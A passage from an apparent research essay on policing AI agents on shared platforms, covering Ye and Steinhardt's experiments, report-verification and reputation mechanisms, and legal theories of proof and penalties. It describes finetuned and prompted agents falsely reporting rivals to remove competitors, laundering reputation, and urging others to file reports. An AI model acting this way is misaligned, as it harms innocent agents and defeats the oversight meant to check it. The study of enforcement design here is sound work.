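Language models may weigh old defections poorly. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw the last two rounds and 20.6% when it saw the last 80. One retaliation stayed in the record for many rounds and prompted more. When the researchers replaced the history with invented cooperative rounds of the same length, much of the cooperation returned, so the record's content mattered, not just its length. Not all of these defections were punishments, since the models could also gain by defecting. Newer models may also behave differently.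 A developer could avoid the problem by computing the likelihood ratio in ordinary code and giving the model that number instead of the full transcript.

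## Reports by rival agents and how they are verified

An enforcer on a large platform can't watch every agent for hundreds of rounds, so it has to rely partly on agents reporting each other. These reports add a source of error, because the reporter may have misjudged the act or may have its own reasons to get the accused removed.

### Why a rival's report is weak evidence

A report is evidence of a violation only if agents are more likely to file it against a violator than against an innocent agent. Suppose a neutral observer is as accurate as the detector described earlier, reporting 90% of violations and 5% of innocent acts. If 20% of acts are violations, a report from this observer raises the probability of a violation from 0.20 to 0.82. A competitor that gains when any rival is removed might also report 90% of violations, but 60% of innocent acts. Its reports have a likelihood ratio of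 1.5, so each raises the probability only to 0.27.

False reports also make honest ones weaker evidence. If half of the observers are neutral, half are competitors of this kind, and the enforcer can't tell them apart, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.325, or about 2.8. A report then gives a posterior of 0.41, which is too low even for the preponderance standard.

An agent with a stake in the outcome can still be a reliable reporter if it gains more from removing a violator than from removing an innocent agent. On the simulated social network that Ye and Steinhardt built, all agents compete for the same votes, so removing any rival helps the reporter. In their fishery, an agent that overfishes threatens everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the actual violator. Models with the same harmful training filed many false reports on the social network but mostly accurate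 ones in the fishery.

Ye and Steinhardt suggest, but have not tested, that a platform could consider the relationship between the reporting agent and the accused, since a report against a direct rival is less likely to be true than one against a distant agent.

### Platforms with dishonest agents

Ye and Steinhardt's experiments cover three environments. On the social network, 16, 32 or 64 agents advertise products, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. Each agent's reward is the number of votes it receives. The chatbot environment has the same numbers of agents, matched in random pairs, and both agents in a pair answer the same request. Five simulated users vote on the answers, and the winner earns 1 point. The fishery has between 4 and 20 agents. Ye and Steinhardt adapted the norms from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code of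 conduct for fisheries.

Half of the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations are meant to comply with the norms, and half are not. The researchers tested four kinds of bad agent in three environments and ran each of the 12 settings with 8 random seeds, with each simulation lasting up to 15 rounds. They finetuned one kind on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the environments, and trained matching good agents on good advice and secure code. They created the other three kinds with prompts. One prompt told the agents to win at all costs, another hinted that they could use the platform's enforcement to get rid of competitors, and a third explicitly told them to misuse the report tool.

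Any agent can report any other once per round, with a written reason. The only sanction is removal for the rest of the run.

On the social network and in the chatbot environment, the finetuned bad agents' reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports. Nobody had trained or told the bad agents to misuse reports. Some stated their motive in their reasoning, including one that reported a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A second base model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly.

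In early trials the chatbot agents rarely reported anyone, so Ye and Steinhardt reminded them to consider both how to improve their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Pairing these questions may have suggested the abuse. However, good agents received the same reminder, and the same pattern appeared in the social network without it.

Prompted agents reported less accurately than finetuned ones. In the fishery, even the prompt that only told agents to win at all costs led to far more false reports than finetuning did. These agents still had a selfish reason to report accurately, but they didn't act on it.

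### Removal on a report, with and without a check

The simplest mechanism, called Naive, removes every agent that anyone reports. It requires no proof beyond a single report, and the reliability of that report depends on who makes it. When the bad agents were finetuned, Naive removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones on the social network and in the chatbot environment. In the fishery, when agents were told to win at all costs, false reports led it to remove most of the population within three rounds.

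In the second mechanism, Checked, a small language model (Qwen3-0.6B) verifies each report. It receives the norms, the reporter's reason and the accused agent's actions over the last three rounds, and returns a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The platform removes the accused agent only if the score is 1, so the agent stays if the verdict is uncertain (0.5).

Checked doesn't punish a reporter whose accusation fails, so the reporter can try again in the next round. Repeated reports are more likely to succeed if the verifier sometimes makes mistakes. If each check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly confirming a violation, an innocent agent that a rival reports in 14 consecutive rounds has a 51% chance of removal. In practice, the checks wouldn't be fully independent, since successive checks cover some of the same actions.

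Backfire adds a penalty to Checked by removing the reporter whenever the verifier rejects its report. Every mechanism treats only a score of 1 as confirmation, so under Backfire an uncertain verdict apparently clears the accused agent and removes the reporter.

This sets a demanding standard for reporters. Suppose *n* equally popular agents share a fixed number of votes. Removing one rival raises each survivor's share from 1/*n* to 1/(*n* − 1), a gain of 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)). A reporter that loses its own place gives up 1/*n*. If the verifier confirms the report with probability *q*, reporting pays only when

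*q* > (*n* − 1)/*n*.

A self-interested reporter would have to be 94% sure that a report would be confirmed with 16 agents, and 98% sure with 64. Under Checked, any chance of confirmation would be enough.

The instructions given to agents in the experiment warned that a report might get its target banned but did not mention a risk to the reporter. The agents saw who had been banned each round, but not why, so they could not work out that risk for themselves. Ye and Steinhardt say that Backfire deters floods of reports, but in their simulations it probably worked more by removing frequent false reporters than by deterring them.

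An honest reporter can lose its place in the same way. Suppose the verifier confirms 80% of reports against violators and 10% of reports against innocent agents, and 90% of an honest reporter's reports are correct. The verifier then confirms 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% of this reporter's reports. The reporter has a 61% chance of losing its place within three reports, mostly because the verifier misses real violations. An agent that never reports anyone avoids this risk, so among good agents, the rule most often penalizes those that do the most to enforce the norms.

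### Giving reporters a reputation

The last two mechanisms keep the reporter on the platform but reduce the weight of its future reports. RepVote gives each agent a reputation of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the verifier has confirmed and *f* the number it has rejected. This is a Bayesian estimate of how likely the agent's next report is to be valid, and it starts as though the agent had already filed two valid reports and one false one. A new agent therefore has a reputation of 2/3. One confirmed report raises this to 3/4, and one rejected report lowers it to 1/2.

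When an agent files a report, RepVote adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. Once that score reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the accused and the score resets to zero. A report from a new agent is just enough to trigger a check. Reputation affects only the standard for opening an investigation, which is lower than the standard for removal. The accused still loses its place only if the verifier returns a 1, as under Checked.

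EscRepVote uses the same procedure but makes each rejected report count for more than the last. The first adds *k* to the denominator, the second adds 2*k*, the third 3*k* and so on. With the default of *k* = 3, one rejected report lowers a new agent's reputation to 2/6, or 0.33, and a second lowers it to 2/12, or 0.17. The table shows how many more times an agent with no confirmed reports would have to report the same target, without help from others, to trigger the next check.

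| Rejected reports | Reputation, RepVote | Reputation, EscRepVote | Reports needed, RepVote | Reports needed, EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 2 | 7 |

Over 14 rounds, a rival that falsely reports the same agent every round can trigger 14 checks under Checked, 6 under RepVote and 4 under EscRepVote. If each check has a 5% chance of falsely confirming the report, the innocent agent's risk of removal is 51% under Checked, 26% under RepVote and 19% under EscRepVote.

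RepVote has a weakness that Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering, in which an agent offsets false reports with true ones. If a share *p* of its reports is false, its reputation settles at 1 − *p*, so an agent that lies in less than a third of its reports can keep its reputation above 2/3 forever. Each of its lies is then enough on its own to trigger a check.

A fixed penalty makes laundering harder but doesn't end it. If every rejected report counts three times, an agent can still lie in just under one report in seven. If the penalty grows with each rejected report, the number of true reports needed to offset the lies eventually exceeds any steady supply. To keep its reputation at 2/3 or more under EscRepVote, an agent needs at least 3*f*(*f* + 1) confirmed reports for *f* rejected ones, which is 6 for one lie, 18 for two and 36 for three. Out of 300 reports, an agent can keep that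 reputation with up to 100 lies under RepVote, 42 under the fixed penalty and 9 under EscRepVote.

These calculations assume that the verifier never makes mistakes and that the agent acts alone. When a verifier wrongly confirms a false report, the innocent target loses its place and the liar's reputation goes up. Several agents with poor reputations can also combine their reports to trigger a check. Ye and Steinhardt saw a few finetuned bad agents send messages asking others to report a third party.

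Growing penalties can't distinguish a patient liar from an honest agent that sometimes gets things wrong. Suppose the verifier rejects 10% of an honest agent's reports. After 30 reports, its reputation is 0.88 under RepVote but 0.60 under EscRepVote, where its report alone no longer triggers a check. After 100 reports, its reputation under EscRepVote is 0.36 and still falling towards zero. This hardly matters in a 15-round simulation, but on a platform that runs for months, the designer would need to let old rejections expire, or the most active honest reporters would gradually lose their influence.

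### What the comparison found

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how quickly it removed violators compared with compliant agents. They plotted the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed over the course of a simulation, then divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give over the same range. This *normalized AUC* is 1 for random removal and higher for a mechanism that targets violators.

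| Environment and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social network, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social network, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social network, hint of abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social network, told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
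| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint of abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint of abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

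Checking reports helped in every setting except the last, where Naive and Checked scored the same to two decimal places. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. In 8 of them, the verifier also processed less text under EscRepVote than under Checked, because reports from agents with poor reputations often triggered no check.

Backfire came first in five settings, all of which used prompts that encouraged agents to misuse reports. Those agents filed so many false reports that a rejected report was good evidence of a bad agent, and removing the agent that filed it was usually right. With finetuned chatbots, Backfire scored 0.72, the lowest score in the table and worse than removing agents at random. In that setting, a rejected report was more often a mistake by a good agent or by the verifier. Backfire removes a reporter after one failed accusation, but how strongly a failed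 accusation indicates a bad agent depends on how common abuse is. A designer who doesn't know what kind of agents will join has good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

The small differences in the table are not reliable. Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote again with other values of *k*, using 4 seeds instead of 8. For the finetuned social network, the default version scored 3.40 in these runs and 2.76 in the main results. That gap is larger than EscRepVote's lead over RepVote in the same setting. With chatbots told to win, the score went from 4.43 to 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64 as *k* rose from 1 to 7, which Ye and Steinhardt attribute to chance. EscRepVote's consistency across settings is therefore better evidence for it than its margin in any one setting.

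A normalized AUC also doesn't measure how many agents a mechanism removes. A mechanism that steadily removes violators three times as fast as compliant agents scores 3, whether it ends up removing 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents or 6% and 2%. The score also doesn't give the probability that a removed agent is guilty, which also depends on the share of agents in violation. At that 3-to-1 rate, 25% of removals are wrongful if half of the agents are violators, and 57% are wrongful if a fifth are.

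### How many false reports were really false

All of these figures depend on another language model, GPT-5-mini, which decided which agents counted as violators. It is a more capable judge than the small verifier that ruled on reports during the simulations. It agreed with a more expensive judge, based on GPT-5.4, on 81 to 89% of agents, but missed about a fifth to a quarter of the agents that the more expensive judge considered violators.

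Ye and Steinhardt call their violation rates conservative for this reason. The same bias inflates the number of false reports, because they counted a report as false whenever the cheaper judge had not flagged its target. The costlier judge found violations by 13% of the agents that the cheaper one had cleared on the social network, 28% in the chatbot environment and 37% in the fishery. If honest reporters picked their targets with any skill, an even larger share of their reports counted as false may have been true. Some removals counted as wrongful may also have been correct.

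Missed violations are unlikely to account for the main finding. They would make both good and bad agents' reports look less accurate, yet the finetuned bad agents on the social network did much worse than the good ones, and some stated their motive in writing. The ranking of the mechanisms is less certain, especially where scores are close. The more expensive judge is also a language model, so the two judges may share biases that this comparison can't reveal.

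In the experiment, the judge that decided who was a violator read the agents' private reasoning, while the verifier read only their actions. An agent that planned to deceive but wrote a harmless-looking post could therefore count as a missed violator, although no enforcer on a real platform could have caught it from the post.

### Adding up accusations

The verifier was instructed to judge whether an agent had violated any norm, not whether it had done what the reporter alleged. An accusation of fraud could therefore get an agent removed for a discriminatory advertisement. The evaluation also counted a removal as correct if the agent had broken any norm in any round.

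Legal scholars have debated whether courts should combine the probabilities of guilt on separate charges. Suppose a defendant faces two independent charges, each with a 0.8 probability of guilt, and the standard of proof is 0.9. Under the *distinct probabilities principle*, which most courts follow, neither charge meets the standard. Under the *aggregate probabilities principle*, the court convicts, because the probability that the defendant committed at least one of the offences is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. This calculation is sound as long as the accusations are equally strong evidence under either rule. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, argue that they aren't, because the rule changes what offenders do and what witnesses are willing to say.

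In their model, a potential offender has two opportunities to commit an offence, each in front of a different witness. Each witness then decides whether to accuse. Witnesses want to see offenders convicted, but some also hold a grudge and would like a conviction whether or not an offence occurred. A witness whose accusation fails suffers retaliation or stigma. The judge understands this setup but sees only the accusations, and convicts if the probability of guilt is high enough.

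The effect on the offender depends on how accusations combine. Suppose a witness accuses with probability 0.6 after seeing an offence and 0.2 otherwise. In the full model these probabilities change with the rule, but holding them fixed shows the offender's incentives.

| Rule | Chance of conviction after 0, 1 and 2 offences | Added by the first offence | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both witnesses must accuse | 0.04, 0.12, 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
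| Each accusation adds 0.5 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One accusation is enough | 0.36, 0.68, 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Pei and Strulovici show that when the penalty is severe and the judge aggregates, the judge can convict only if both witnesses accuse. If one accusation were ever enough, two would make conviction certain, since each accusation raises the probability of at least one offence. Nobody would then risk an offence, so every accusation would be false and the judge would have no reason to convict. The cartel faces the same difficulty when a price war can only punish innocent firms.

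Since both witnesses must accuse, a second offence is much riskier than the first, and offenders stop at one. A witness who saw an offence can therefore infer that the other witness saw nothing and may not back up the accusation. A witness who saw nothing infers that the other probably did see an offence, with a chance of about 82% when the standard of proof is 0.9 and the penalty is very severe. Someone with a grudge therefore has more reason to expect support for a false accusation than a real victim has for a true one.

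As the penalty grows, witnesses become almost as likely to accuse after seeing nothing as after seeing an offence, and the likelihood ratio of two accusations falls towards 1. Such weak evidence can raise the probability of guilt to the 0.9 standard of proof only if it was already close to 0.9. Offences therefore become so common that the prior probability of guilt approaches that standard. Adding more potential witnesses makes each one more likely to accuse, but their reports together contain less information.

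Judging each charge separately avoids this. Each accusation then adds the same amount to the chance of conviction, so committing one offence doesn't affect the incentive to commit another. Knowing what one witness saw doesn't help predict what the other saw. The risk of retaliation then even makes accusations more credible, because it deters people with mild grudges more than it deters those who saw an offence.

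Suppose grudges follow a normal distribution. A witness that saw an offence accuses if its grudge is at least one standard deviation above average, and a witness that saw nothing accuses if its grudge is at least two above. An accusation is then 7 times as likely from a witness that saw an offence as from one that saw nothing (a likelihood ratio of 7). If higher risks raise both cut-offs by two standard deviations, accusations become much rarer but the ratio rises to 43.

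This argument relies on strong grudges being rare. On a platform where half the agents would gladly remove any rival, they aren't, and a revised version of the paper takes such differences into account. Pei and Strulovici (2021), in the later *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, look for the rule that minimizes offences while keeping the share of wrongful convictions below a limit π. They use an index *R*, which is higher when fewer witnesses would make false accusations. When the gain from an offence is small relative to the penalty, letting each accusation add equally to the chance of conviction is best if

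*R* > 1 + (1 − π)/(2π).

Otherwise the best rule is to convict only when both witnesses accuse. If grudges have a standard normal distribution and seeing an offence shifts a witness's cut-off by one standard deviation, *R* is about 2.7, and counting accusations equally is better once the designer accepts more than about 23% wrongful convictions. With a limit of 50%, counting accusations equally leads to about 0.37 expected offences per potential offender, compared with 0.50 when both witnesses must accuse. With a limit of 10%, requiring both accusations is better but still leads to about 0.9 expected offences per potential offender. When witnesses are the only evidence, a strict limit on wrongful convictions can leave very little deterrence.

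The problem is smaller when a verifier examines the accused agent's actions, because a true report can then succeed without a second witness. The theory applies more directly to acts the platform can't inspect, such as a threat in a private message that only its recipient can read.

In the model, the effect of penalizing reporters depends on when the penalty applies. Backfire penalizes a reporter whenever an accusation fails, which corresponds to retaliation in the model. This can make reports more credible if the enforcer judges each one separately, but it discourages agents from reporting first if conviction requires several reports. Penalizing an accuser only after new evidence exonerates a convicted target has the same effect in the model as making witnesses care more about whether the accused is guilty, and it doesn't punish a witness whose true report failed to convince.

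Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on language models. Ye and Steinhardt found that false reporting hardly changed when they varied the number of competitors, which suggests that their agents responded little to such subtle incentives. More capable agents might respond more.

### Why a milder penalty can make reports more informative

Pei and Strulovici find that an enforcer that has to aggregate accusations can sometimes get better information by lowering the penalty. With a penalty in an intermediate range, the judge can convict on a single accusation with some probability without deterring every offence. Offenders then face the incentives in the last row of the table above, where the first offence adds more risk than the second, so someone who offends at all might as well do so twice.

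This reverses what witnesses infer about each other. A witness who saw an offence now expects the other witness to have seen one too, so it is less afraid of accusing alone, while a witness who saw nothing expects no support and has more reason to stay silent. Accusations become more informative, and the share of people who offend falls. When failed accusations harm the accuser enough, the designer can make that share as low as they like by choosing a suitable penalty. On a platform that removes agents permanently, switching to temporary suspension might in principle have this effect.

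The drawback of this remedy is that the remaining offenders commit several offences instead of one. The penalty also has to fall within a range that depends on how much an offender gains, which the designer may not know. The 2021 version adds that conviction probabilities of this kind do no better than letting each accusation count equally. Reports are about as informative under both, but multiple offences are considerably more common when conviction depends mostly on a single accusation. A milder penalty is therefore mainly useful to an enforcer that can't commit to judging each accusation on its own, such as a platform under pressure to remove an agent that has almost certainly broken some rule, even though nobody can prove which.

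## How the threshold and the size of the penalty change behaviour

Agents that expect punishment change their behaviour before anyone judges them. Some stop committing violations, which is called *deterrence*. Others avoid harmless or useful acts that an enforcer might mistake for violations, which is called *chilling*. Kaplow gives the example of doctors who avoid high-risk patients for fear of malpractice suits. Agents in Allelopathic Harvest suffered a similar loss when they kept recolouring berries to avoid looking like free-riders.

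The cost rule leaves out both effects because it treats the act as given and covers only the response to it. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) models them and concludes that the posterior in the case at hand is a poor guide for setting the threshold.

### The best threshold in Kaplow's model

Kaplow's model has two groups of actors. Those in the first can commit a harmful act that costs others *h*, and those in the second can perform a harmless act that looks similar. Each actor knows which kind of act it can take and how much it would benefit. The enforcer examines a fraction π of all acts and obtains a score for each act it examines. Harmful acts tend to score higher. The enforcer imposes a penalty *s* whenever the score exceeds its threshold, so it penalizes a share *p*₁ of the harmful acts it examines and a smaller share *p*₀ of the harmless ones. Actors go ahead when their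 benefit exceeds the expected penalty, which is *b*₁ = π*p*₁*s* for the harmful act and *b*₀ = π*p*₀*s* for the harmless one. In the basic version, the penalty is a fine that transfers money without any loss.

A lower threshold raises both expected penalties. This changes the behaviour only of actors whose benefit is close to the expected penalty, since the rest either act anyway or already refrain. At the best threshold, the gain from the last violations deterred equals the loss from the last harmless acts chilled:

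*f*₁(*b*₁) × (*h* − *b*₁) = γ × *r* × *f*₀(*b*₀) × *b*₀.

On the left, *f*₁(*b*₁) is the density of would-be violators at the margin, or how many decide not to act for each small rise in the expected penalty. Stopping one of them prevents the harm *h*, but the violator loses its benefit *b*₁. On the right, *f*₀(*b*₀) is the density of harmless actors at their margin, each of whom loses a benefit of *b*₀ by not acting, and γ is the size of the harmless group relative to the harmful one. The factor *r* is the increase in *p*₀ for each unit increase in *p*₁ as the threshold falls. It equals the likelihood of a score exactly at the threshold given a harmless act, divided by the likelihood of that score given a harmful act.

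Suppose a violation does 50 points of harm, and the expected penalty is 20 points for the harmful act and 5 for the harmless one. A slightly lower threshold would add 1 point to the first penalty and half a point to the second. If 10 agents give up the harmful act for each point added, the gain is 10 × (50 − 20) = 300 points. If 40 agents give up the harmless act for each point added, the loss is 0.5 × 40 × 5 = 100 points. The enforcer should therefore lower its threshold. As the threshold falls, the gain from each further violation deterred shrinks and the loss from each further harmless act deterred grows. Normally, the gain and loss from lowering it slightly further eventually become equal.

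Agents that would act whatever the enforcer did don't enter this calculation, but they affect the posterior. Suppose 200 harmful and 100 harmless acts still occur. With *r* at one half, the probability that a score exactly at the threshold came from a violation is 200/(200 + 0.5 × 100), or 0.80. Now suppose there are also 9,900 agents that value the harmless act enough that a penalty of this size would not stop them. The probability falls to 0.04, but the gain and the loss from moving the threshold are still 300 and 100 points. Kaplow shows that even at the best threshold, the posterior for the weakest case that leads to a sanction can lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

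When the posterior probability of a violation is 0.04, nearly every sanction close to the threshold would be wrongful. This is acceptable in Kaplow's model because the fine costs society nothing and the agents that pay it still prefer to act. Neither assumption is safe when the sanction is removal from a platform.

The condition also requires information that enforcers seldom have. An enforcer can estimate a posterior from past cases, but to find the margins it has to see how behaviour changes when the threshold moves. Developers of AI agents can get this information more easily than lawmakers, because they can run the same simulated population under two thresholds and count the harmful and harmless acts that disappear.

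### How a stricter threshold can punish more innocent agents

Demanding more evidence reduces wrongful sanctions for any given set of acts, but it also changes which acts occur, so wrongful sanctions may not fall overall.

Raising the threshold can increase the number of wrongful sanctions, because more agents then perform harmless acts. Suppose 1,000 agents could each perform a harmless act, the penalty is 100 points, and the enforcer wrongly sanctions 10% of these acts. The expected penalty is 10 points, so only agents that would gain more than 10 points act. If 100 agents do, the enforcer wrongly sanctions 10 of them. Now suppose a higher threshold cuts the error rate to 5%, and so the expected penalty to 5 points. If 600 agents would gain more than 5 points, they now act, and the enforcer wrongly sanctions 30 of them. Kaplow's general condition is that wrongful sanctions increase whenever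 the number of harmless acts grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

The posterior can get worse too. Suppose the enforcer sanctioned half of 100 violations before the change. Afterwards it sanctions only 40%, but weaker deterrence has raised the number of violations to 125, so it still sanctions 50 violators. Wrongful sanctions have risen from 10 to 30, so their share of all sanctions has risen from 17% (10 of 60) to 38% (30 of 80). Anyone who judged the enforcer by that share would conclude that it had lowered its standard.

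No innocent agent is worse off in this example. The original 100 face half the risk they did before, and the other 500 have taken a risk they consider worth taking. A count of wrongful sanctions leaves out the harmless acts that agents avoided for fear of punishment.

A stricter standard of proof can increase wrongful sanctions, which Kaplow considers especially plausible when enforcement starts with a visible harm and an unknown culprit, as in a car theft. The stricter standard weakens deterrence, so there are more violations to investigate, and each investigation may fall on an innocent person. If each violation leads to one investigation, and violations rise from 100 to 150 while the share of investigations that end in a wrongful sanction falls from 4% to 3%, wrongful sanctions rise from 4 to 4.5. The same risk applies to a platform that looks for a culprit only after something has broken.

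### The case for judging each agent on its own evidence

The main reply open to defenders of the traditional standards is that a sanction is a judgement on a particular agent. Under Kaplow's condition, an enforcer may punish an agent that is probably innocent because doing so deters others, or spare one that is almost certainly guilty because few would-be violators are close enough to the margin to be deterred. Tribe's argument about respect for the accused applies here because it concerns what an enforcer owes the accused agent, whatever the effect on everyone else.

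Kaplow tries to accommodate this view by counting each wrongful sanction as a social loss in itself, but finds that this could raise or lower the best threshold. A higher threshold makes each harmless act less likely to be punished, but it also encourages more agents to perform such acts and so risk a wrongful sanction. The same ambiguity arises if sanctions cause any other loss, such as the loss of a useful agent's work. Kaplow also points out that an enforcer that cared only about correct and incorrect sanctions would, oddly, regard deterrence as a loss, because it removes opportunities for correct sanctions. If the enforcer cared about the ratio of right to wrong outcomes, it could improve that ratio by arresting innocent people and acquitting them.

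These replies answer someone who wants as few wrongful sanctions as possible, but not someone who thinks it wrong to punish any agent that is probably innocent, because the second objection doesn't depend on the total number of wrongful sanctions. A designer who takes both views seriously can set a minimum posterior probability of guilt for every sanction, then use the effects on behaviour to choose among the thresholds that meet that minimum.

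### Harmless acts, borderline acts and clear violations

A designer can change both the threshold and the penalty, and changing them together can achieve results that changing only one cannot. Suppose an enforcer gives every act an evidence score. The scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless acts, 1 for borderline acts and 2 for clear violations. Borderline acts are permissible but close to breaking the rule, so sanctioning one is wrongful. The enforcer starts with a threshold of 1 and a penalty of 100 points.

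| Act | Sanction rate, cut-off 1 | Sanction rate, cut-off 2 | Expected penalty, cut-off 1, penalty 100 | Expected penalty, cut-off 2, penalty 100 | Expected penalty, cut-off 2, penalty 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 16% | 2% | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Borderline | 50% | 16% | 50 | 16 | 27 |
| Clear violation | 84% | 50% | 84 | 50 | 84 |

The gap between the sanction rates for clear violations and harmless acts is widest at a cut-off of 1. This kind of threshold follows from older economic models, in which actors choose only between a harmful act and doing nothing. But at this cut-off, half of all borderline acts also draw a sanction, so an agent would avoid any borderline act worth less than 50 points.

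Moving the cut-off to 2 protects borderline acts but weakens deterrence, because clear violations worth between 50 and 84 points become profitable. Multiplying the penalty by 0.84/0.50, or 1.68, restores the expected penalty for clear violations to 84. The expected penalty for borderline acts is then 27, a little over half of what it was before the cut-off moved, and the expected penalty for harmless acts is about a quarter of what it was.

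The improvement comes from ignoring the weakest evidence. Scores between 1 and 2 are equally common among borderline acts and clear violations, at 34% of each, so they don't help tell the two apart. Scores above 2 are about three times as common among clear violations as among borderline acts. The higher cut-off penalises only acts that score above 2, and the heavier penalty makes up for penalising fewer acts.

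Kaplow proves a general version of this. In his basic model, whenever the penalty is below the maximum, a designer can raise the penalty and the threshold together to deter harmful acts equally well while discouraging fewer harmless ones. He presents this result as a companion to a 1968 argument by the economist Gary Becker, who favoured the highest possible penalties because they allow a government to spend less on catching people.

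The designer has to change both the penalty and the cut-off. Raising the penalty to 168 while keeping the old cut-off of 1 would raise the expected penalty on borderline acts from 50 to 84. With a learned enforcer, the cut-off may move in the wrong direction, as it would in the berry game if the bonus rose with the penalty.

### Why penalties shouldn't keep growing

Repeating the step, with a cut-off of 3 and a penalty of 530 points, again keeps the expected penalty for clear violations at 84 and lowers the expected penalty for borderline acts to 12. The table continues the series and adds a measure of harm, which starts at 100 and rises with the square of the penalty.

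| Cut-off | Penalty that keeps deterrence constant | Expected penalty, borderline acts | Expected harm, borderline acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 168 | 27 | 90 |
| 3 | 530 | 12 | 128 |
| 4 | 3,698 | 5 | 369 |

If harm is proportional to the penalty, each step helps. If harm rises with the square of the penalty, the first step helps slightly and the second leaves borderline agents worse off than they were at the start. The harm from many sanctions probably grows faster than their length. For example, an agent can catch up on its work after an hour's suspension but may lose all its users after a month's.

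*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) applies this assumption to a firm that screens applicants who can fake their data. In its example, an applicant just short of approval can earn a credential, which lowers their payoff by 0.6 points, or fake an asset report, which lowers it by 0.2. Getting caught leaves the applicant 2 points worse off than approval would. If the firm catches 5% of fakes, faking lowers the expected payoff by 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 points, so the applicant fakes. If it catches 40%, faking lowers the expected payoff by 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

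Only the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty matters to someone deciding whether to fake, so a firm can deter faking with frequent checks and mild penalties or with rare checks and harsh ones. But checks also flag some honest applicants. In the model, the firm's accuracy peaks at the lowest level of checking that deters faking. Further checks only flag more honest applicants, and eventually qualified people stop applying.

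The choice between detection and severity depends on who bears the harm of false accusations. A firm that ignores this harm picks the harshest penalty available, which lets it check less. Someone who counts it, and for whom it rises with the square of the penalty, picks a penalty of

√[2(*qα* + *c*) / (*κqα*)],

where *q* is the share of honest applicants, *α* the rate of false flags relative to true ones, *c* the cost of detection and *κ* the weight on the harm. The temptation to fake doesn't appear in the formula. If faking becomes more attractive, the right response is to catch more fakes, with the penalty unchanged.

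With values from one of their simulations (*q* = 0.5, *α* = 0.16, *c* = 0.12 and *κ* = 0.22), the formula gives a penalty of about 4.8. To deter an applicant who would gain 0.85 by faking, the firm must catch 18% of fakes, and it wrongly flags 2.9% of honest applicants. With a penalty of 8, the largest value in that simulation, it would need to catch 11% and would wrongly flag 1.7%. The higher penalty leads to fewer false accusations, but each does 2.8 times as much harm, so the total harm to honest applicants is 68% higher.

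Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's conclusion depends on their assumption that harm rises faster than the penalty. The conclusion also applies to the number of checks, which isn't the same as the evidence threshold. In their model, more checking adds true and false flags in a fixed proportion, whereas a lower threshold adds cases with weaker evidence. Kaplow makes the same distinction and finds that extra enforcement effort discourages fewer harmless acts than a lower threshold that deters harmful acts equally well, though the effort costs money.

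This gives the enforcer in the three-type example another option. If it had been examining only half of all acts, it could move the cut-off to 2, keep the penalty at 100 and examine 84% of acts. Deterrence would be as strong as before, the expected penalty on borderline acts would again fall by nearly half, and no agent would suffer a larger penalty. When software scores acts automatically, examining more of them often takes few extra resources.

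Another problem with harsh but rare penalties is that they deter only agents that know the expected penalty or can learn it. With a cut-off of 4, the enforcer sanctions 2% of clear violations, so an agent that learns by trial and error commits about 44 on average before its first penalty, and training will have rewarded it for most of them. A platform also can't take more from an agent than the agent has. And if minor violations already carry the maximum penalty, an agent that has decided to commit one has no reason to stop at a minor one. Kaplow's result favours maximum penalties even for acts that do little harm, and he notes that this adds to an existing tension between economic models and legal practice.

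### Good reasons that nobody can check

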